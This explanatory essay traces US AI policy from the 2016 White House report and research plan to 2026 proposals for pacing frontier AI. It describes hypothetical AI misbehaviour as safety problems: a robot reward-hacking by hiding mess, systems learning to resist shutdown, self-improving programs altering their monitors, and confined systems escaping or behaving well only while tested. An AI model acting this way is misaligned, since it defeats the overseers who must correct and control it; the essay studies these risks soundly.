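Officials were more curious about general AI than the Pittsburgh programme suggests. At the workshops and other meetings, they asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was approaching. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes the policy report's account of these conversations. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control.

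### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei's talk on 27 June mostly summarised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper he had released that month with five colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine-learning system. It describes five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

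Two of the problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. The first is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything in an office that the robot should leave alone. The second is "reward hacking", in which the robot finds a way to score well without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, cover the mess up, or hide from people who could point out more.

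Sometimes the designers know what they want but cannot check often enough that they are getting it. The robot, for example, should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Asking people about every object would take too much of their time, so the robot has to behave well after only occasional answers. The paper calls this problem "scalable oversight".

Even a robot with the right objective can do harm because of how it learns. "Safe exploration" means trying new things without causing a disaster. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Robustness to distributional shift" means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may not detect the important differences.

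The obvious solutions tend to fail, as the vase example shows. Designers might try to discourage side effects by penalising the robot for any difference between the present state of the office and its initial state. But a colleague who moves a chair also increases that difference, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving chairs. A better method is to compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. "Nothing" is hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control them. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives the robot very little influence, because it can only press the button or not.

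Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence in the paper because they thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it speculative and imprecise. They still expected their five problems to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and worked with less supervision. In Pittsburgh, Amodei reportedly described fears about general AI as extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that it was best to start with the safety of current systems.

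This approach lets researchers test their ideas on existing systems and find out which ones are wrong. But a method that works on a cleaning robot may not work on a machine clever enough to get round it. Andrew Critch of MIRI made this argument in comments to OSTP. He wrote that machine-learning researchers often find it quicker to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance, and that they should not approach superintelligent machines that way. He wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

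### New York

The last workshop, "AI Now", took place on 7 July, and its full title limited it to the near term. OSTP held it with the National Economic Council and New York University. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google co-chaired the workshop, which covered inequality, health, labour and ethics. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), it focused on decisions that people would have to make in the next five to ten years.

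Some of the harms the speakers described had already happened. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had found that Google showed ads offering to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black. She wanted elected politicians to set the standards for such systems and suggested safety tests like those for consumer products, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Lucy Suchman, who studied people's interactions with machines at Lancaster University, doubted that a robot could care for elderly people and suggested paying human carers more.

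Jason Furman, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, was worried that the US was using too little AI. He said so at the start of his speech and returned to the point often, according to Business Insider's *Obama's top economic advisor doesn't like the idea of giving people money*. When the White House published its economic report in December, he made a similar point and called it "our biggest economic concern", GeekWire reported. He was speaking as an economist who expected AI to raise productivity and wages, so the remark does not show what he thought about long-term risk.

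The Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) quotes Furman's warning that people might keep their jobs only by accepting lower wages. He gave the example of supermarket cashiers competing with self-service kiosks. He preferred education, training and help with finding jobs to a universal basic income, which he said would make the distribution of income worse if it replaced existing anti-poverty programmes.

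### The Request for Information

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its call for written comments on 27 June, the day before the public workshop in Pittsburgh, and closed it on 22 July. Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words. The *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists eleven topics. The first four match the subjects of the workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. The next six cover research and its applications, including the most pressing questions in the field, gaps in research, training for scientists, cooperation between disciplines, useful data sets and incentive prizes. The eleventh is anything else that OSTP should consider. None of the topics mentions general AI, although people worried about it could write under "safety and control" or the eleventh topic.

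Felten and Lyons released the 161 replies in September. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) prints them in full. They range from detailed proposals to a single line recommending "Clarke's three laws", by which the respondent probably meant Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A truck driver asked the government to prevent AI from taking truck drivers' jobs.

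Three of the first 27 responses were warnings that people could lose control of AI. A member of the public cited the film *Terminator* and expected self-aware robots to work only for their own survival. A respondent at Air Force Space Command asked the government not to let AI become all-powerful. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought spontaneous rebellion was probably the least likely route to dangerous AI and worried more that people might build it on purpose. In a fourth response, Mark Finlayson of Florida International University rejected the idea of machines running amok and thought the danger was that the profits of whole industries would go to a single company or person.

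MIRI published extracts from 14 later responses. Eight raise concerns about general AI or superintelligence, and four express doubt about such concerns. The other two, from Google and its research laboratory X, focus on the safety of practical systems. When the first 27 are included, at least 11 of the 161 responses raise long-term risk and at least five express doubt about it. The totals could be higher, because the two groups contain only 41 responses. The counts are also a poor guide to the balance of opinion, because MIRI chose its extracts for relevance to AI safety and long-term outcomes.

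### What the respondents wanted

The organisations most worried about long-term risk mainly asked for research. Nick Bostrom, replying for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four topics that he considered ready for funding. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are among the five problems in the paper by Amodei and colleagues. Another was "interruptibility". A system that learns to maximise its reward may also learn that being switched off would reduce that reward, which would give it an incentive to resist. The institute had worked with Google DeepMind on ways to remove that incentive. Bostrom's last topic was how a machine could work out what people want without direct feedback, even when they behave irrationally.

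Nate Soares of MIRI, an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence, asked for work combining machine learning, the mathematical study of decision-making agents, and methods for proving that programs behave as intended. He also wanted policymakers to encourage companies and countries to cooperate rather than race to build advanced AI. But he recommended against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI might do so much good soon. The National Science and Technology Council reported that those who replied to OSTP generally advised against broad regulation too.

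Huw Price of the University of Cambridge made a more general case for taking the subject seriously. He recalled that the mathematician I. J. Good had once guessed that the economic value of an "ultraintelligent" machine might be a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Good added that he did not know whether the value would be positive or negative.

Google DeepMind contributed most visibly at the New York workshop, where its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman discussed medical data, according to GeekWire. The company was teaching a program to detect eye disease from a million scans, and Suleyman described the independent panel that reviewed its work in Britain. Google itself replied to the Request for Information, recommending engineering research of the kind described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

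The doubters raised several objections. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming conscious and acquiring a will of their own. That is a fair reply to the *Terminator* response, but not to Soares, who explicitly rejected the Hollywood story. He worried that programmers might give a machine goals that were not quite what they intended, and that it would pursue them too well. A machine could do this without being conscious, as in the example of the cleaning robot that hides a mess.

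Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better objection, writing that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not speak as if the danger were known. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. These arguments are good reasons to be cautious about forecasts and expensive policies, but weaker reasons to oppose modest spending on research, which is most useful before anyone knows how large a danger is.

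The AAAI's reply shows that the two sides differed little on research. The AAAI told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and it blamed the successes of Watson and AlphaGo for giving the public a false idea of what machines could do. But it also called for a new, government-funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It went further than MIRI on rules, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them.

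## The report Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence

The White House policy report has 39 pages of text and 23 recommendations, nearly all of them about AI that existed in 2016 or was close to use. In it, the National Science and Technology Council discusses medicine, transport, education, policing, jobs, cyberattacks and weapons. One example is a digital tutor that trained Navy recruits to run computer systems. The recruits frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience. Another is a study of cancer diagnosis in which software alone misread 7.5 percent of images of lymph node cells and a pathologist misread 3.5 percent, but the two together misread only 0.5 percent.

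The council favoured small steps on regulation. It said officials should first check whether existing rules covered the risk from a product that used AI, and adapt the rules if they did not. The Federal Aviation Administration had just taken a similar approach to small drones. Its rule, which took effect in August 2016, let licensed operators fly them in daylight, up to 400 feet and within sight, and the government planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety built up. This method works when failures are small enough to learn from, but does not suit a failure that humanity might not survive. The council considered that possibility separately.

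### Attention to long-term risk

The main passage on superintelligence is four paragraphs on page 8, about 340 words. General AI also comes up on page 7, where the council defined it and estimated when it might arrive, and on pages 23 and 24, in a discussion of forecasting. Page 25 and the covering letter each have one sentence on the subject. Together these passages fill less than three of the report's 39 pages. Neither the executive summary, which may be the only part many officials read, nor the conclusion mentions general AI or superintelligence.

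None of the 23 recommendations names them either. Recommendations 10, 11 and 12, for officials and companies to look out for milestones in AI, come closest, because the preceding text shows that officials hoped to detect the approach of general AI. They are still borderline cases, because the executive summary justifies monitoring by the "strategic importance" of AI and the need for early warning of changes in other countries, reasons a government might give for monitoring any valuable technology. Recommendations 13, on basic research, and 19, on safety engineering, might also reduce long-term risk, but the council supported them mainly with arguments about economic growth and dependable machines.

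The council set aside no money for long-term risk. It put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.2 billion for 2016, but did not say how much of that, if any, went to research on controlling very advanced systems. The subcommittee that produced the report came closest to being responsible for long-term risk, since its duties included watching for "important technology milestones", but it was a coordinating committee rather than a research organisation.

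### The argument on pages 7 and 8

The council began with the gap between narrow and general AI. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made "little headway". The council therefore agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. To warn against optimism, it noted in a footnote that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but this took forty.

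The council then described the fear of an intelligence explosion that ends with people losing control of their future or dying out. It contrasted this with a more hopeful view, held by many researchers, in which intelligent machines work as people's assistants and teammates.

The report took no position on which view was right. It argued that the government did not need to know, because the policies it should adopt "in the near-to-medium term" were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation for extreme risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. The council concluded that long-term concerns deserved some attention but "should have little impact on current policy".

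Information about the future helps people make a decision only if it could change what they decide. Someone who will take an umbrella anyway has no use for a weather forecast. If the council was right, officials could stay out of a bitter dispute about superintelligence and lose nothing by it. But the council did not demonstrate its main premise, because it did not list and compare the policies that would suit each case.

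In practice, the council's argument depends heavily on when general AI will arrive. If the policies really are the same, the date makes no difference, but they are most likely to be the same while the danger is distant. HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* accepted the council's logic but objected that the council had assumed the long-term concerns were in fact long-term.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that the council also treated long-term concerns and concerns about general AI as the same thing. Other writers have since used "long-term" for any lasting effect of AI, such as an arms race or a permanent shift of power between countries, which could happen without general AI. The argument on page 8 does not cover those possibilities.

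### Twenty years, or 2040

In their covering letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith were more specific, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence in the next 20 years. That forecast runs until October 2036, nearly ten years from now, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2016.

On page 23, the council cited a survey of AI researchers, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014). Eighty percent of respondents thought people would eventually build human-level AI. Half of all respondents thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of it by 2040.

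The letter and the survey are hard to reconcile, though they do not strictly contradict each other, because the letter looked 20 years ahead and 2040 was 24 years away. Suppose a researcher in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2040. If the researcher thought it equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it had not arrived already, the chance by 2036 was 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 percent. The researcher might reasonably have thought later years more likely than early ones. If the yearly chance grew steadily from zero, the chance by 2036 was 0.5 × (20/24)², or about 35 percent. To get below 10 percent, the researcher would have had to put more than 40 percentage points on the last four years. So about half the experts in the survey probably gave a substantial chance to something that Holdren and Smith called very unlikely.

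The council called the results of such surveys highly uncertain, with good reason. It cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review looked at 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most of them put general AI at most 20 years away. Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people make them, and their own respondents gave a similar answer.

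Experts had been wrong for sixty years, which was a reason to distrust their forecasts and to be unsure. Yet the covering letter's "very unlikely in the next 20 years" is a confident 20-year forecast. One of the council's own footnotes gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then only 14 years off, to centuries away. The evidence in the report supports "we do not know, but probably not soon" better than it supports the letter's forecast.

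### Where the same policies would do

Present and distant dangers call for the same action in several areas, most clearly in computer security. An agency should stop intruders from stealing or corrupting its AI systems whether it is worried about fraud or about someone releasing a machine that nobody can control. The council recommended that AI and cybersecurity staff consult each other, which makes sense in both cases.

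Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon told the Pittsburgh workshop that nobody could see clearly how AI algorithms reached their results, so developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of a mistake this might prevent. A photo-captioning program was accurate on a high percentage of all photographs but labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Tests aimed specifically at human faces could have caught the error.

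Someone who worries about superintelligence would want these tests too, but would also have reason to want other safeguards. Moore's method relies on people thinking of the bad outcome first, and the more capable a machine is, the less likely they are to think of everything it might do.

In Recommendation 19, the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It explained that engineering fields usually begin as a craft practised by talented amateurs using intuition, then pass through a commercial stage with skilled practitioners and rules of thumb, and later develop established theory and rigorous methods. It considered parts of AI still "as much art as science", while the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants had long experience of managing risk and proving to others that a design was safe. To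 show what AI engineers had to learn, the council quoted the list of problems with the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The same chapter contains the report's strictest sentence. The council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers cannot reach "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. Applied to superintelligence, this standard would be very restrictive, since nobody in 2016 knew how to establish such confidence. But no recommendation would have enforced it, and it covers only deployment, not development. Recommendation 19 is similarly weak. The council endorsed the discipline that the AAAI had asked for, but addressed the recommendation to the professions and attached no funding.

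*Bridging the Gap* (2021) later made a more general case for this kind of policy. By then, people who worked on AI policy had split loosely into two camps, one focused on present harms and the other on more powerful future systems. The paper proposed what legal theorists call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same action for different reasons. Safety engineering is a good candidate because a carmaker and a researcher who fears extinction can both want it without resolving their disagreement.

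### Where the policies would differ

Agreeing on a type of policy doesn't settle how much to spend on it. Suppose a $100 million research programme reduces the chance of some disaster by one in a thousand. If the worst that AI could do is cause a $10 billion industrial accident, the programme prevents $10 million of damage on average and is a waste of money. If AI could cause a $100 trillion disaster, the programme prevents $100 billion of damage on average, and the government should fund it immediately. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why "investing in research" can mean very different budgets, and the council's argument gives no basis for choosing among them.

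Recommendation 13 calls for the government to prioritise basic and long-term AI research, and for both federal and private spending to increase steadily. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. Economic studies that the council cited suggest that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the best level for growth. Researchers also told officials that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity, and that enthusiasm and funding for AI had collapsed before.

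This is a standard argument for public research, and a strong one if faster progress in AI is good. The council thought it was, and said that a large increase in funding would lead to "faster progress on AI". Someone who feared superintelligence might want more research on controlling AI but not on making it more capable, at least until the control research had caught up. The council had mentioned research on managing the challenges of advanced AI on page 8, but Recommendation 13 leaves it out, so agencies could have followed the recommendation by funding only work on more capable systems. Whether the recommendation is sound therefore depends partly on whether the fears are justified. In 2016 the practical difference was probably small, since general AI seemed far away and companies were already expected to do most of the work.

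### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Limits on the training of AI are a harder test of the "same policies" argument. Dario Amodei, who in 2016 had described fears about general AI as extreme versions of accident risk, now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. On 30 November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and auditing, and admit independent evaluators to work inside the company. The law would also limit the speed at which AI could be used to improve AI, and govern the pace of the most advanced development as a whole.

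People who think superintelligence is a fantasy could still support the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. AI might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and Amodei mentioned both. In a June 2026 essay, he had defended compulsory testing by comparing AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people when companies design or operate them badly. That argument is close to the council's own approach to regulation.

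The speed limit is much harder to defend on those grounds. Lifland (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. AI companies have used AI for years for routine work such as writing code that filters data. Amodei wants to prevent the opposite extreme, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, where each AI builds its successor without people intervening or understanding. To prevent this, the law would make a company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

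Ordinary product safety gives little reason for such a rule, since a model that is safe enough to sell should also be safe enough to help the engineers who built it. The wait makes sense mainly if AI might improve faster than people can check it, a rapid rise that the council thought far from certain in 2016. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked Amodei's campaign to fears that self-improving AI could become difficult to control and threaten humanity's existence. If those fears are unfounded, the wait delays useful technology and achieves little, except perhaps to give workers slightly longer to adjust. A government therefore has to decide how seriously to take the fears before deciding whether to pass this law.

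Amodei would let the government block a company from training a model internally, as well as from releasing it commercially. Regulators do not normally stop a carmaker from building a prototype, because a car that stays in the factory cannot hurt the public. They would want that power over AI only if a model could do harm before it was sold, for instance by escaping or being stolen.

In 2016 the council wanted the government to deal with present risks and pay for research on later ones. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, rejects that as insufficient. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must also slow down the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up.

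People who share the fear still disagree about policy because they disagree about how hard AI will be to control. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small. He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian governments must not build it first. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US seeks a deal with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm, but complained that Amodei asserted his optimism more than he argued for it.

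Their disagreement has practical consequences. Lifland estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Such a delay would help if safety researchers need a few more months, but would hardly matter if they need ten years.

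Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

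The council's argument was a reasonable guide for most federal policy in 2016, apart from the size and direction of the research budget, and these proposals do not prove otherwise. The council spoke only of the near-to-medium term, and no laboratory then had a model worth delaying for this reason. Even MIRI, which worried about superintelligence more than almost anyone, had advised OSTP against broad regulation. But the argument was bound to become less reliable as AI improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the remaining problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that waits therefore needs to know what evidence would lead it to act.

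### Milestones and secrecy

The council proposed watching for milestones. The researchers officials consulted disagreed about which milestones would show that general AI was approaching. Some expected narrow systems to take on broader and less structured tasks until a single system could do most things. One milestone would be a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. Others noted that AI used different methods for different kinds of problem, and expected progress to come from combining them. They would look for one method that could handle problems that had previously needed several.

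Other researchers thought general AI depended on solving particular technical problems. They most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. A model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

These milestones are interesting but would be poor warnings that general AI is close. The household robot needs a body, so software could equal people at most mental work long before a machine could make a bed. The council also did not say how many problems a single method would have to handle before it counted. Most importantly, it did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, so officials could have followed the recommendations perfectly, noticed that general AI was close, and still had no plan.

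Recommendation 10 asked the council's AI subcommittee to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It asked the subcommittee only to "consider" reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 asked the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries. The council also suggested that researchers could make forecasts by repeating surveys often enough to notice when experts changed their minds, running prediction markets that reward people for being right, and studying trends in publications and patents.

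Most of these methods require companies to be open about their work. In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research, and the laboratories regularly published their findings. The council warned that competition might make the laboratories more secretive, which could make progress harder to monitor and increase public concern. Recommendation 12 therefore asks companies to keep the government informed about their progress, including milestones they might reach soon. The request had no legal force, and a company would have the strongest commercial reason to keep quiet when it was near a breakthrough, which is when the government would most need to know. Companies would have to accept Amodei's evaluators, who would address the same problem by having roughly the same access as employees.

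### Obama's interview with Wired

President Obama also trusted in early warning. On 12 October 2016, the day the report came out, *Wired* published his conversation about AI with Joi Ito, director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab. According to MIT News, Obama was guest-editing the magazine's November issue and had chosen Ito for the discussion.

Obama said his impression from talking to his top science advisers was that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". Ito said that a few people thought it was close. Jezebel's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* reports this exchange and adds that Obama was focused on the economy because most people were not spending much time worrying about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion.

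MIRI published more of Obama's remarks. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He said he had spoken to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligent machines, and he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was approaching. He thought that if it was three or five decades away, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

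This is close to the council's position and has the same weakness. It depends on people seeing general AI coming early enough to act, but Obama did not explain why the warning would come decades ahead instead of months. He also advised keeping somebody "close to the power cord". That is sensible for most machines, but not for one that has learned to resist interruption, a problem Nick Bostrom had raised with OSTP that summer.

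### Reactions to the report

MIRI called the report "very promising". It was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate about the risks of AI and supported research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council had also discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on the mistakes of past AI forecasts. MIRI's reading was generous, because the words it praised come from the paragraph in which the council concluded that superintelligence should have little influence on policy, and they do not appear in any of the 23 recommendations. But most governments had shown no interest in the subject two years earlier, and a small research institute had reason to welcome even a few lines of support from the White House.

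The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, approved of the report because the administration was hesitant to add burdensome regulations. It also wanted officials to pay more attention to the entrepreneurs who turn research into products.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, recommended the report as balanced and comprehensive in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), published in the journal *AI and Society*. He wrote that it "wisely ignores" the Singularity and repeated the council's two reasons for doing so: the event was far off, if it happened at all, and the immediate policies were the same in either case. He said the recent successes had all been in narrow AI and called such programs, including those that play Go, "idiot savants". He saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve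 in the foreseeable future.

The council described the danger and gave an argument for setting it aside, so "ignores" is not quite accurate. Bundy endorsed that argument without testing it, and his criticisms were about nearer problems. He noted that the council had not said how to make machine learning explainable, though a doctor who takes responsibility for a diagnosis needs to know the reasons for it. It also said little about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collected. He thought AI might destroy jobs faster than society could adapt, causing a period of mass unemployment even if new jobs came later. He also wanted the public to learn the difference between narrow and general AI, because people naturally assume that a machine that is brilliant at Go could at least cope with driving a car.

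In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016), who had published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, objected to the council's remark that many people had compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will eventually produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. He thought artificial brains could differ in intelligence as much as buildings differ in size. He expected the rich to buy the best ones and use them to become richer, while ordinary people would no longer understand the most important policy discussions. He suspected, without giving evidence, that officials knew all this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public.

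Hibbard argued that the council had underestimated AI and so made weak recommendations on openness. It had asked for transparency in AI systems that state and local governments bought with federal grants and used to make important decisions about people. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, including those of private companies, and he wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems around the world as it already searched for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some of this could be justified without any fear of superintelligence, and Hibbard himself cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. But few people who expected only better narrow AI would have funded a worldwide search for powerful AI, so that proposal, made within seven weeks of the report's publication, depended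 on the fear of superintelligence.

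## The national AI research plan and its later editions

The policy report called for more long-term research on AI but left the subjects of that research to the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, published the same day. The plan got less press coverage, as the Computing Community Consortium (2016) noted the following week, but it contains the most specific proposals on long-term risk in the White House's 2016 documents.

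### What the plan could commit

A task force of officials from science, defence, intelligence and health agencies wrote the plan in the 17 weeks after the subcommittee ordered it. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA led the group. Matheny and another member, John Launchbury of DARPA, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control.

The task force had to set priorities for government-funded research, both in government laboratories and in universities, and especially for work that companies were unlikely to fund. It expected industry to keep increasing its investment in AI but to neglect projects without a clear near-term profit. It was also concerned about foreign competition. The United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning, according to figures in the National Science and Technology Council's plan.

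The plan did not add to or divide up the $1.1 billion the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. In a National Science and Technology Council covering letter dated 13 October, two senior officials explained that agencies would continue to follow priorities suited to their own missions and budgets. The task force also left regulation and the effects of AI on jobs to others. Agencies could cite the plan to support a budget request, but the plan did not require them to start any projects.

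The plan has seven strategies:

1. Invest in long-term AI research.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and deal with the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Create shared public data sets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

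The plan's two recommendations are for agencies to build a common framework for coordinating the first six strategies and to study the supply of researchers. Neither mentions long-term risk, although the first covers it indirectly because it applies to the whole safety strategy.

### General-purpose AI as a goal

In the first strategy, the task force treated general AI as something the government should help build. It wanted systems with "the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence" in learning, language, reasoning, creativity and planning. Such systems were expected to take decades, which the task force gave as a reason for sustained federal support.

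The plan divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, which peaked in the 1980s, programmers interviewed human experts and wrote down their knowledge as "if-then" rules. The resulting programs could reason about narrow problems but could not learn. The second wave, from the 2000s, was machine learning. The task force thought a third might be starting, in which systems would explain their results and use past experience to solve unfamiliar problems.

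Unlike the policy report, the plan mentions AlphaGo. The National Science and Technology Council listed Go among six kinds of task at which machines had first surpassed people since 1997, and said these milestones seemed to be coming faster. But it used AlphaGo mainly to show the limits of narrow AI, including how inefficiently the program learned. AlphaGo played as many games in training as a person could play in hundreds of years, whereas a Go master has played only a few thousand.

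The same subcommittee, co-chaired by Ed Felten, was responsible for both documents. It named AlphaGo in one of them, so national pride is less likely to be why the other doesn't mention the program. Neither document treats AlphaGo's victory as a sign that general AI was close.

The plan's passage on building general AI does not discuss its dangers, which come up eleven pages later under safety. The task force did not say whether research on control should come before research on capability, and it noted that the order of the strategies did not indicate their importance.

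### The safety strategy

The task force, citing a Defense Department presentation, gave four reasons why an AI system might be unsafe. The system may meet conditions its designers never considered. If it continues to learn after its release, its behaviour may become hard to predict. People may use it in ways that affect its performance. Finally, its programmed goals may differ from the intended ones, because human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions. The task force called this last problem "goal misspecification", and the cleaning robot that hides a mess is an example.

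Most of the research that the task force proposed in response would be useful for ordinary products. It wanted systems that could explain their results, since doctors need reasons for a diagnosis and the methods that are easier to explain tend to be less accurate. It also wanted better ways to check that a system meets both its written specification and its users' needs, and defences against attackers who corrupt training data or disguise objects to fool a camera.

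In one successful example of monitoring, NASA had developed software that learns how a machine normally behaves and reports departures from that pattern. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version that predicted failures in a valve on a military transport plane, and almost immediately saved ten times that amount in maintenance and delay costs.

### Four aims for self-improving systems

The final part of the safety strategy, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", is only two sentences long, at 93 words. In the first, the task force wrote that AI systems might eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. Such a process might lead to an intelligence explosion, but the task force did not predict one, and the plan does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. In the second sentence,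 the task force called for research with four aims.

**Self-monitoring** means building a system that checks whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals. The plan's ethics strategy describes a related design, in which a separate monitor judges whether each action is legal and ethical. This design comes from a paper co-written by Oren Etzioni, the speaker at the Seattle workshop who thought there would be ample time to deal with general AI. A self-improving program is harder to monitor than a mechanical part such as a valve, because the program might alter the monitor.

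**Confinement** means preventing a system's release while people evaluate it. The simplest version is an isolated computer. But the evaluators still have to learn something from the system, and every channel that lets information out could allow escape or manipulation. They also need tests that a capable system cannot pass just by behaving well while confined.

**Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want, so programmers would not have to specify every goal. Nick Bostrom had proposed the same topic to OSTP. This is difficult because people's actions do not reliably show what they want. A system that watched a smoker buy cigarettes every day might conclude that the smoker did not want to quit.

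The task force's last aim was value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification". A system might rewrite itself many times, so even a small risk of damaging its goals at each step could add up. If each rewrite had a 99 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they would survive 100 independent rewrites would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A mathematical proof could remove this risk, but it would have to cover future versions of the program that nobody had yet seen.

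Value learning is hard to combine with this kind of resistance. A system that learns what people want must be able to revise its conclusions, so researchers would need to protect its learning method while leaving those conclusions open to correction. If they protected a wrong conclusion as well, the proof would guarantee that the system kept it.

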